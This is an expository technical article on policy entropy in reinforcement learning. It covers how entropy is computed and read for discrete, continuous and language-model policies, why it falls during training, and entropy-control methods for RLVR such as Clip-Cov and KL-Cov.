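# Policy entropy as a measure of exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning

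## What policy entropy is asked to measure

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Policy entropy measures how randomly the agent chooses its actions. It is zero when the agent always picks the same action in a given situation, and highest when every available action is equally likely. Engineers plot it alongside the reward during training as a sign of how much the agent is still exploring. Many also increase it deliberately by adding a term to the training objective that rewards randomness.

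### The exploration–exploitation dilemma

A person eats out every evening and chooses between two restaurants, one familiar and one new. The diner is the agent, the choice of restaurant is the action, and the reward is 1 for a good meal and 0 for a bad one. The state is the situation in which the agent chooses. Here it is the same every evening, so this is a two-armed bandit, the simplest kind of reinforcement-learning problem. In a video game, the state would be the position on the screen, and each action would change it.

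The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The value of a state, V(s), is the reward the agent can expect on average from that state onward if it follows its policy. Suppose the familiar restaurant serves a good meal 60% of the time and the new one 80%, but the diner doesn't know this and goes to the familiar one nine evenings out of ten. The value of that policy is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62 good meals per evening.

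Going to the familiar restaurant uses what the diner already knows, which is exploitation. Going to the new one risks a bad dinner but provides information, which is exploration. A diner who never explores stays at 0.6. One who tosses a coin every night averages 0.7, even after learning which restaurant is better. To reach 0.8, the diner must explore for a while and then mostly stop, without being told when to stop.

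### How a policy-gradient update works

Policy-gradient methods represent the policy as a function with adjustable parameters θ, usually a neural network, and change the parameters directly so that actions that turned out well become more probable. The usual estimate of the direction in which to move is

g = average over the sampled actions of [ ∇θ ln π(a|s) × A(s,a) ]

The first factor is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely in state s. The second is the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better the action did than the policy's average in that state. Q(s,a) is the expected reward after taking action a and following the policy from then on. For the diner, the new restaurant has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.62 = +0.18 and the familiar one has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.62 = −0.02. A positive advantage raises an action's probability and a negative one lowers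 it.

The diner can't see these numbers and has to estimate them from single meals. One good dinner at the familiar restaurant gives an estimated advantage of 1 − 0.62 = +0.38, so the update makes the worse restaurant more likely. Only the average update over many evenings goes in the right direction. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) proved that the average update goes in the right direction for a family of such rules, which he named REINFORCE. Current methods descend from this family.

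However, a learner that improves on average can still be misled by an unlucky run. Williams pointed to a simple two-action learner of this family that always ends up choosing one action with certainty. Its expected movement at every step is towards the better action, but it can still settle on the worse one. He compared it to a random walk that drifts towards one of two absorbing barriers but sometimes hits the other first and never leaves. A diner who has a few good nights at the familiar place and a bad one at the new place can get stuck in the same way.

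Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a later policy-gradient method that limits the damage a single batch of data can do. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several optimisation steps on each batch, which with the plain formula often produced destructively large changes. They therefore worked with the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its probability when the agent collected the data, and maximised the average of

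min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where clip holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If the diner's probability of visiting the new restaurant was 0.10, the objective improves as that probability rises to 0.12 and is flat beyond it. For an action with a negative advantage, the objective stops improving once the probability has fallen by a fifth. The minimum is there for the opposite case, in which an update has gone the wrong way: the unclipped term then takes over and pulls the probability back.

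This rule, called clipping, removes the incentive to go further. But as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes, it does not bound the ratio itself, and updates driven by other data can still carry a probability past the limit. Clipping still worked well when Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

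### Language models as policies

A language model fits the same description. It writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability distribution the network computes over its vocabulary at that point. Unlike the diner, who had two actions and one state, the model has many thousands of actions and almost never encounters the same state twice. Its reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete.

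For some years the reward came mostly from a second network, trained to imitate human judgments of quality. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced that network with a program that checks answers, and named the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model answers a question, typically in mathematics or code, and receives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise. Some versions subtract a point for a wrong answer instead. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that in both cases every token in the answer gets the same reward, so an unnecessary step in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive one.

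PPO needs an estimate of V(s) to work out the advantage, and for language models that usually means training another network about as large as the model itself. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without it. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, the model wrote 64 answers to each question, and the advantage of answer i was its reward compared with the rest of the group:

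A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one answer in four is correct, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. DeepSeekMath used a learned reward model, but the same calculation works when a program checks the answers. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) describes PPO and GRPO as the usual choices for RLVR.

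The formula also shows how much this kind of training depends on what the model happens to write. Suppose the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. A group of 64 answers then contains a correct one about 6% of the time. In the other 94% of cases, all the rewards are equal, so no answer scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) identifies the main difficulty of RLVR as a reliable but rare reward in an enormous space of possible answers. This is something like the diner's bandit again, but with far more options, most of which give no reward.

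### Why entropy became the gauge

Some reinforcement-learning methods don't need a random policy. Q-learning, the main alternative, learns an estimate of Q(s,a) for each action and, without added exploration, would always take the action with the highest estimate. Engineers most often add exploration with the epsilon-greedy rule, under which the agent ignores its estimates with some small probability and picks an action at random. A person chooses that probability, which can stay at 5% however certain the estimates become, so anyone who wants to know how much the agent explores can look it up.

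A policy-gradient agent has no such setting. It draws its actions from the policy it is training, so, as *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2019) points out, the policy's own randomness has to supply the exploration. Chance events in the environment may add some variety, but the agent does not control them. If the diner's probability of trying the new restaurant is 10%, the chance of never going there in thirty evenings is about 4%. At 1% it is 74%, and the diner has almost no data with which to correct a mistaken opinion. At zero, the diner can never correct it. The same update that makes a policy better at exploiting thus also reduces its new experience, so it is natural to want a number that tracks how far this has gone.

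Entropy is also practical to use. The network already computes the probabilities, so calculating their entropy takes very little extra computation, and it requires no knowledge of the environment, the number of visited states or what a good solution looks like. Because entropy is differentiable, engineers can put it directly into the training objective. Williams observed in 1992 that when an agent's actions are continuous numbers drawn from a bell curve, controlling the width of the curve amounts to controlling how much the agent explores, separately from where it explores.

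The idea of rewarding entropy is a year older than that paper. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used variants of REINFORCE to search for the highest points of several mathematical functions. Each trial was a single guess followed by a score, with no sequence of states. Plain versions tended to stop at local peaks. One variant, called REINFORCE/MENT, also maximised entropy and did especially well on tasks with a hierarchical structure. Entropy was used here to search a set of candidate solutions, not to explore an environment.

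The entropy bonus became widely used with A3C, an algorithm that trains many copies of an agent in parallel. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) added the policy's entropy to the objective, credited Williams and Peng, and reported that this improved exploration by "discouraging premature convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies". The next year, Schulman and colleagues included the same term as an option in PPO "to ensure sufficient exploration". The weight on the bonus, called the entropy coefficient or α, has been a standard setting in policy-gradient software ever since.

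### Three claims about one number

Someone who watches an entropy curve to judge exploration, or raises α to improve it, assumes that entropy measures how random the agent's actions are, that raising entropy makes the agent explore more, and that more exploration produces a better final policy. These are three separate claims, but the literature tends to merge them. *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020) explains "a more random policy" as "more exploration" in a parenthesis. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes from spreading probability over actions to better exploration in one sentence.

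Entropy measures randomness, but in reinforcement learning several different things can be random. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the entropy of actions, of the states an agent visits, of a language model's next token and of its complete answers, and warns that they are not interchangeable. For example, a model may vary its wording between attempts and still write the same solution every time. According to Taricco, low token entropy can mean confident reasoning, premature collapse or overfitting, depending on the stage of training and the test.

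For the diner, choosing at random is at first a way to explore, because there are only two actions and each random visit to the less familiar restaurant is an experiment. But after a thousand dinners at each place, a diner who still tosses a coin every evening has the highest possible entropy and learns almost nothing. Entropy depends only on the current action probabilities, not on what the agent has already tried. In an environment with many states, random actions may also cancel out and leave the agent close to where it started.

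Ahmed and colleagues give the usual argument that entropy improves the final policy, because an agent that samples too few different states and actions may converge to a poor one. But they describe this exploration benefit as something people believe, and they set out to test it. In a small grid world, they calculated the gradient exactly from the rules of the environment, so the agent did not need to explore. Adding entropy still led to better policies, which means that a better score after raising α does not prove that the agent explored more. In the PPO paper's robot comparison, Schulman and colleagues used no entropy bonus, and PPO still beat the older methods on almost every task. This result is evidence only against the need for a bonus, since the policies still drew their actions at random from a normal distribution.

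## How policy entropy is computed and read

Policy entropy is the average surprise of the agent's own choices. The surprise of an action is −ln π(a|s), which is zero if the agent was certain to take the action and grows as the action becomes less likely. For a diner who goes to the familiar restaurant nine evenings in ten, the familiar restaurant has a surprise of 0.105 and the new one 2.303. The average is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. In general,

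H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

where the sum runs over all actions and an action with probability zero adds nothing. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats. Some programs use base 2, which gives bits, and the same policy then has a number 1.44 times as large.

### Four policies with four actions

The table gives the entropy, in one state, of four possible policies for an agent that can move up, down, left or right on a grid.

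| Policy | Action probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 4 |
| Deterministic | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.349 | 1.42 |
| Softmax of scores 2, 1, 0, −1 | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 0.948 | 2.58 |

With V actions, entropy ranges from 0 to ln V, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. A deterministic policy has entropy 0, and a uniform policy has entropy ln V. An epsilon-greedy policy with four actions and an epsilon of 0.1 chooses at random a tenth of the time. Those random choices are spread evenly over all four actions, including the greedy one, so the greedy action has probability 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925.

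Most neural-network policies use the softmax. The network gives each action a score, called a logit, and the action's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of these powers over all actions. For the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, the powers are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. *CoupVisor* (Huynh, 2026), a study of the bluffing card game Coup, divides the logits by a temperature before this step. A temperature of 0.5 would lower the entropy of the policy in the table to 0.456 nats, and a temperature of 2 would raise it to 1.245 nats.

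The last column is e raised to the entropy, which is the number of equally likely actions that would give the same entropy. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the effective number of actions explored per episode, but it does not count the actions an agent has tried. Over a thousand steps, the epsilon-greedy agent with 1.42 effective actions would try each of its three less favoured moves about 25 times.

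Entropy also doesn't depend on which actions get the probability. An agent that always makes the worst move has an entropy of zero, like one that always makes the best. An agent that picks one action 89% of the time and a second 11% of the time has about the same entropy as the epsilon-greedy agent (0.349 nats), although the epsilon-greedy agent keeps trying all four actions.

### Continuous actions

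When an action is a real number, such as the force a motor applies, the policy is a probability density and an integral replaces the sum:

H = −∫ π(a|s) ln π(a|s) da

This is differential entropy. Most such policies are normal distributions with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The surprise of an action is then ½ ln(2πσ²) + (a − μ)²/(2σ²). Since the squared deviation averages σ², the last term averages ½, and

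H = ½ ln(2πeσ²) = 1.419 + ln σ

The entropy of a normal policy is 1.419 nats at σ = 1 and −0.884 nats at σ = 0.1. Negative values are valid because densities can exceed 1. For example, a uniform distribution over an interval of length 0.5 has a density of 2 everywhere and an entropy of −0.693 nats. As a continuous policy becomes deterministic, its entropy approaches minus infinity, so zero is not a minimum and has no special meaning. A normal policy has zero entropy at σ = 0.242.

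The entropy of a continuous policy also depends on the units of the action. Suppose a policy draws the distance a robot moves its gripper from a normal distribution with σ = 0.1 metres. If the distance is measured in centimetres instead, σ becomes 10 and the entropy rises from −0.884 to 3.722 nats, though the robot moves exactly as before. Changes in entropy are safer to read than levels, because halving σ lowers the entropy by 0.693 nats in any unit. Because of this dependence on units, e raised to the entropy is a length rather than a number of actions. For a normal policy it is 4.13σ, the length of the interval over which a uniform policy would have the same entropy. If the policy draws several action components independently, their entropies add, so a policy with σ = 1 for each joint has an entropy of 1.42 nats for one joint and 8.51 for six.

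Motors have limits and normal distributions do not. Many controllers therefore draw a number u from the normal distribution and send the motor a = tanh(u), which always lies between −1 and 1. This squashing compresses the outer parts of the number line into narrow strips near the two ends. The density there rises in proportion, and the entropy needs a correction:

H(a) = H(u) + average of ln(1 − tanh²(u))

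The expression inside the logarithm is the slope of the tanh curve. This slope is never above 1, so the extra term is never positive. The extra term has no simple formula, and programs usually estimate it from samples of u.

With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the correction is about −0.75 and the entropy of the action is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.693 for an interval of length 2. If σ grows to 3, the entropy of u rises by 1.1 nats, but the entropy of the action falls to about −1.1, and more than 60% of the actions lie within 0.1 of an end of the range. An engineer who logs the entropy of u would see the policy appear to become more random, while the motor mostly receives commands near its two extremes.

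Some newer policies have no convenient density at all. A diffusion policy, for example, produces an action by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) estimates the entropy of such a policy by drawing K actions in the same state and measuring the distance ρ from each one to its k-th nearest neighbour:

H ≈ ψ(K) − ψ(k) + ln c + (D/K) Σ ln ρ

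Here D is the number of action components, c is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions, and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. Tightly packed samples have small distances between them and so give a low entropy.

### Which states enter the average

Entropy is defined separately for each state, but a training log shows one number for the whole policy, usually the mean over the states in the latest batch. States that the agent visits often therefore count for more. The sign may also be reversed. The sample PPO output in Stable-Baselines3's *Logger* documentation lists an "entropy_loss" of −1.06, which is the negative of the average entropy. This value rises as the policy becomes less random. The output also includes a standard deviation for the agent's noise, which indicates continuous actions, so the 1.06 nats should not be read as 2.9 effective actions.

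Mean entropy can stay constant while the policy changes substantially. Suppose an agent with four actions chooses between two of them with equal probability in every state. Its mean entropy is 0.693 nats, or 2 effective actions. Later, it always takes the same action in half of the states and chooses evenly among all four in the other half. The mean is (0 + 1.386)/2, which is again 0.693, although the agent no longer explores in half of the states. Logging a histogram of the entropies, or just the share of states below 0.01 nats, would reveal the difference.

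The mean entropy can also change when the policy has hardly changed. Suppose an agent in a maze picks uniformly at random among four moves at junctions and always walks straight on in corridors. If it spends half its steps at junctions, the mean is 0.693 nats. One update at an early junction might send it down a route where four in five steps are in corridors. The mean then falls to 0.277 nats, although the agent behaves as before at every other junction.

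Pooling actions from all states before calculating entropy gives a different quantity from policy entropy. A driver who always stops at red and always goes at green has a policy entropy of zero, but if half the lights are red, the pooled actions have an entropy of 0.693 nats. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) estimates the two separately, drawing 1,000 actions in every state to estimate the entropy given the state. The pooled entropy depends heavily on which states the agent meets. *Does Learning Imply a Decrease in the Entropy of Behavior?* (2015) compared the observed entropy of a robot's actions with the entropy expected if the robot met all its states equally often. In the first four trials, the robot met its states almost at random. Its encounters later became more structured, then more random again under the seventh and eighth policies, which received less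 reward than the fifth and sixth.

Measuring entropy on a set of probe states is one way to separate changes in the policy from changes in the states the agent visits. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* draws its probe states from the replay buffer, which stores the agent's past experience. If the probe states stay the same throughout training, any change in mean entropy must come from the policy.

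This matters even more with language models, since two versions of a model almost never write the same text. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, therefore feed each version the same fixed text and compare the distributions position by position. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, took answers written by a fully trained model with 14 billion parameters and calculated the entropy at every position with versions from different stages of training. The untrained and fully trained models shared 86.67% of the positions in their highest-entropy 20%.

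A weakness of fixed probe states is that the agent may stop visiting them as it improves, and its entropy there then no longer affects the data it collects. It is useful to log both the average entropy over visited states, which describes the agent's current experience, and the average over fixed states, which describes how the policy itself has changed.

The entropy value also depends on which policy's probabilities go into the formula. After several PPO steps on one batch, the policy in training differs from the one that collected the data. Wang and colleagues calculate entropy with the policy in training, even when an older version generated the text.

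### Token entropy and sequence entropy

For a language model, the entropy at position t of an answer is the usual sum over the V tokens of the vocabulary:

H_t = −Σ p(token) ln p(token)

The probabilities depend partly on the sampling temperature, so two readings are comparable only if the temperature is the same. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, average H_t over the tokens of each answer and then over answers and questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, use the same definition. But Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, takes one mean over all positions in the batch. For example, if a 100-token answer averages 0.6 nats and a 900-token answer averages 0.1, the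 mean by answer is 0.35 and the mean by token is 0.15.

Both versions average over a very uneven distribution. Wang and colleagues collected over a million tokens from an 8-billion-parameter model working on competition mathematics. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) likewise found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy added almost nothing to the total. The next token is nearly certain at most positions, so the average mainly reflects the minority where the model could continue in several ways.

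Those positions are often where a sentence begins with a word such as "wait" or "thus". Papamichalis and Ruane split the vocabulary into connecting words and formatting, which they call scaffold, and everything else, which they call content. If s is the total probability of the scaffold tokens, then

H = H_b(s) + s × H_scaffold + (1 − s) × H_content

where H_b(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) is the entropy of the choice between scaffold and content. Suppose the model uses a connecting word half the time, picks evenly among four of them, and otherwise knows exactly what comes next. Its entropy is 0.693 + 0.5 × 1.386 + 0 = 1.386 nats, none of it about the content of the next token. Papamichalis and Ruane argue that a reward for formatting could lower the average entropy while the model's exploration of content stays the same.

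Still, the choice of connecting word can affect what comes next. "Wait", for example, may send the model back to check its work. In one reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane measured 0.81 nats of shared information between the connecting word and the first content token after it.

Sequence entropy is the entropy of the distribution over complete answers. No program could list all possible answers, but the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

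sequence entropy = expected value of (H_1 + H_2 + … + H_n)

where n is the length of the answer. It is a sum where the logged token entropy is an average, and length therefore affects them differently. A model that averages 0.2 nats over 500 tokens has a sequence entropy of about 100 nats. One that averages 0.1 nats over 2,000 tokens has about 200, so its token entropy is half as large and its sequence entropy twice as large. If a model with 30 nats spread over 100 tokens learns to add 200 tokens of fixed boilerplate, its average falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and its sequence entropy stays at 30.

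The two quantities also differ in scale. An average of 0.25 nats corresponds to only 1.28 effective tokens per position, but over 100 tokens it adds up to 25 nats, equivalent to about 70 billion equally likely answers. Many of these may differ only in wording, so policies with equal entropy can behave quite differently.

Outside language models, the counterpart of sequence entropy is the sum of policy entropies along a sequence of states, which Taricco calls the causal entropy. Taricco distinguishes it from the entropy of the whole trajectory, which also includes randomness in the environment. When a language model only writes text, the environment adds no randomness, so the two are equal.

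### The cost of a full vocabulary

Entropy is simple to calculate for a language model, but it can take a lot of memory because the formula needs the probability of every vocabulary token at every position. Xu and colleagues trained on batches of 256 answers of up to 3,000 tokens each. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the scores for a batch of full-length answers would be 115 billion numbers, or about 460 gigabytes at four bytes each. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes this table of scores as one of the largest items in memory when the vocabulary is large.

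Training libraries avoid holding the whole table at once. verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning with language models, can calculate entropy for 2,048 positions at a time, which in this example takes about 1.2 gigabytes for the scores. It also rearranges the formula so that it never takes the logarithm of a tiny probability:

H = ln(Σ e^score) − Σ probability × score

For the softmax policy with four actions, this gives 2.440 − 1.493 = 0.948, up to rounding. When the vocabulary is split across several processors, a function in NVIDIA's *nemo rl.distributed.model utils* combines the parts. Its documentation defines the result as the sum of p ln p, without the minus sign, which is another reason to check the sign before reading a curve.

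Entropy can also be estimated from only the tokens that the model actually wrote, which requires storing fewer numbers. *No Free Lunch* (2025) writes the average token entropy both as the full sum over the vocabulary and as the expected value of −ln π for a sampled token. The network still scores the whole vocabulary, but the program keeps only one number per position, which the policy update needs anyway. The estimate is right on average but noisy for any single token. For the diner's policy, whose entropy is 0.325, one evening gives an estimate of either 0.105 or 2.303, and the typical error is about 0.66. Averaging over 10,000 independent choices reduces the typical error to less than 0.01.

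This shortcut works only if the samples come from the policy being measured. Suppose the diner's old policy went to the new restaurant 10% of the time and an update has cut this to 1%. The true entropy has fallen from 0.325 to 0.056. But averaging the new policy's −ln π over evenings sampled from the old policy gives 0.47, which looks like an increase. This average is a cross-entropy, which equals the old policy's entropy plus the divergence between the two policies.

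Adding the sampled estimate −ln π(a|s) to the training objective as an entropy bonus has no systematic effect if the sampled action is held fixed during differentiation, because the resulting gradient averages to zero. Taricco gives the correct gradient as the average of −(ln π(a|s) + 1) × ∇θ ln π(a|s), which raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones.

### Comparing one reading with another

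Entropy is most informative within a single run, where the action space, the units and the method of averaging stay the same. In the GRPO run that Xu and colleagues analysed, the average token entropy began near 0.25 nats, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and ended close to zero. Verma reported that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. In both runs, entropy fell because the model's choices became less varied. The difference between the two starting values means little because the models and tasks were different.

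Entropy is harder to compare across action spaces. An entropy of 0.7 nats is half of the maximum for four actions but only 24% of the maximum for eighteen. Dividing by the maximum helps with discrete actions, but the result still depends on how an engineer listed them. If two of four equally likely buttons do the same thing, the entropy of the policy is 1.386 nats, but the entropy of the behaviour is 1.040 nats. Continuous actions have no finite maximum entropy to divide by unless their range is bounded.

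Higher policy entropy does not always mean better exploration, even when the comparison is fair. Zhang and colleagues trained simulated cars to escape from behind two slow vehicles, which required slowing down and dropping back before overtaking. Every agent chose from the same nine combinations of acceleration and steering, and entropy was averaged over the steps of each episode. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards entropy at every step, kept a higher entropy and a larger effective number of actions for longer than a version that also learned from a simple rule-based driver. The version with the rule-based driver overtook in every test, while plain soft actor-critic never did and instead followed the slow cars at a safe distance.

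## Why entropy falls as a policy learns

Policy entropy usually falls during training because most updates raise the probability of actions that were already likely. How far it falls depends on each action's probability before the update and on how far the update moved its logit (its score before the softmax).

### The covariance rule

Suppose an update changes the logit of action a by a small amount Δz(a). Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so an action gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average:

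Δπ(a) ≈ π(a) × (Δz(a) − average Δz)

where the average weights each action by its probability. Entropy is −Σ π(a) ln π(a), and small changes in the probabilities change it by −Σ Δπ(a) × (ln π(a) + 1). The changes Δπ(a) add up to zero, so the 1 has no effect. Putting the first formula into the second gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) × (Δz(a) − average Δz) × ln π(a) = −Cov(ln π(a), Δz(a))

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy therefore falls when an update mostly raises the logits of likely actions, and rises when it mostly raises the logits of unlikely ones.

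For example, an agent that chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.802 nats. If an update changes only one logit, by Δz, the rule becomes ΔH ≈ −Δz × π(a) × (ln π(a) + H). The table shows the effect of raising that logit by 0.1.

| Action's probability | Change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.031 |
| 0.2 | +0.016 |
| 0.1 | +0.015 |

The exact change for the favourite is −0.0315, so the approximation is off by about 1%. Reinforcing an action lowers entropy when the action's surprise, −ln π(a), is smaller than the entropy, or equivalently when its probability is greater than 1 divided by the effective number of actions. Here the effective number is 2.23, so reinforcing any action with a probability above 0.45 makes the policy less random.

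Lowering a logit has the opposite effect, so discouraging a likely action raises entropy and discouraging an unlikely one reduces it. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested all four cases on a language model in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*. They applied clipping only to tokens with a probability above 0.7 or below 0.3 and trained the others normally. Reinforcing likely tokens and suppressing unlikely ones reduced entropy, while the other two kinds of update increased it.

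### How rewards move the logits

The rule holds for any softmax policy as long as the update is small. What depends on the training method is how a reward turns into a change in the logits. In the simplest case, every action in every state has its own adjustable logit, and the average policy-gradient update is

Δz(a) = η × π(a) × A(s,a)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, combined this with the covariance rule to predict when entropy falls.

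In the example with three actions, if only the favourite earns a reward of 1, the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7, and entropy falls by about 0.099η per update. If only the rarest action earns the reward, entropy rises by about 0.032η. The fall is about three times as fast as the rise because the update for each action is proportional to how often the agent tries it. The agent therefore strengthens a rewarded action it already favours faster than it learns a rare action with a higher reward.

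Learning can therefore raise entropy at first. The diner starts with an entropy of 0.325, and the average update shifts visits towards the new restaurant, which is better. Entropy rises to 0.693 when the diner splits evenings equally between the two restaurants, then falls towards zero as the diner chooses the new one more and more often.

This rarely happens with a pretrained language model, because its likely tokens are already right more often than its unlikely ones. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) point out that if the starting model's confidence matches the reward well, advantages and log-probabilities rise together and entropy has to fall. They also derive a version of the rule for networks in which actions share parameters, so that reinforcing one action also changes the logits of others, depending on how much their gradients overlap.

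The factor π(a) can also reduce variety among equally good options. Suppose a model continues with "so" 60% of the time, "thus" 20% of the time and a wrong step otherwise, and the first two always lead to a correct answer. Both words have an advantage of 0.2, but the logit of "so" rises by 0.12η and that of "thus" by only 0.04η. The model comes to prefer "so" more strongly, although both earn the same reward. Papamichalis and Ruane derive this effect for whole groups of tokens. Even when every token in a group has the same advantage, each token's average update is proportional to its probability. They also show that the covariance splits exactly into parts for connecting words and for content, so a researcher can work out which kind of token caused a fall in entropy.

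For a continuous action drawn from a normal distribution, entropy falls exactly when the standard deviation σ shrinks. A policy-gradient update reduces σ when an action less than one σ from the mean does better than average, and increases it when an action further out does. On average, updates shrink σ if the reward curves downwards around the mean, as it does near a peak, even if a higher peak exists elsewhere.

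### Covariance in language-model training

Cui and colleagues compared the rule with a real training run of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using GRPO without clipping. They treated each complete answer as a single action. For every question, they calculated the covariance, across the model's answers, between an answer's log-probability divided by its length and its probability multiplied by its advantage. The curve of this covariance closely resembled that of the entropy decrease. Both were large early in training and then levelled off, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was higher for easy questions, where the model's confidence was a better guide to the right answer.

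A positive average could come from all tokens equally or from a few extreme ones. Cui and colleagues gave each token a score, the product of how far its log-probability and its advantage were from their batch averages. The mean score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. They then designed two methods that restrict only such tokens:

- Clip-Cov selects tokens with scores between 1 and 5 at random, up to 0.02% of the batch, and removes them from the update.
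- KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest scores, 0.2% of the batch for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the one with 32 billion. It adds a penalty for moving their probabilities away from the values they had when the model wrote the answers.

At least early in training, Clip-Cov must be mostly protecting unlikely tokens in wrong answers from further suppression, although Cui and colleagues describe the problem mainly as over-reinforcing confident tokens. The average log-probability early in such runs is around −0.3, so even a certain token, with a log-probability of 0, is only 0.3 above the average. With eight answers per question, the largest possible advantage is 2.65, so a confident token in a correct answer scores at most about 0.8. A token with a probability of 5% in a wrong answer scores about 4.7 when six of the eight answers are right. Protecting such tokens also helps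 exploration, because suppressing an unlikely token lowers entropy.

The table shows average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems, which verl's *Recipe* (2025) also lists. Clip-higher is an earlier method that raises PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
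| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO after GRPO's had levelled off. At 32 billion parameters, the largest gains were on two years of AIME, an American competition with 30 questions a year, where KL-Cov raised scores from 21.8 to 36.8 and from 16.2 to 30.8. Clip-Cov scored slightly below plain GRPO on AMC, another competition, at both model sizes. Dropping more tokens or strengthening the penalty raised entropy further, but Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy they set and the model's performance.

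Later results with these methods are mixed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma's account of training a search agent, Clip-Cov held entropy in a band that drifted slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 nats, after earlier attempts to control entropy had failed. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that Clip-Cov had the best average over five benchmarks for a 3-billion-parameter model and KL-Cov had the best for a 7-billion-parameter model. With Clip-Cov, the larger model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and did not recover. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer in the required format. Because almost every response was wrong, most updates had no reward signal to learn from, and Clip-Cov had nothing to restrict.

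### What clipping adds

Besides rewards, reusing data may contribute to the fall in entropy. PPO and GRPO use each batch for several updates, for example four in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) and eight in Cui and colleagues' main experiments. According to Petrenko and colleagues, this reuse amplifies the loss of entropy. But entropy can also collapse without it. When Xu and colleagues trained a version of GRPO with one update per batch and a learning rate 2.8 times as high, entropy fell almost exactly as it did with eight updates.

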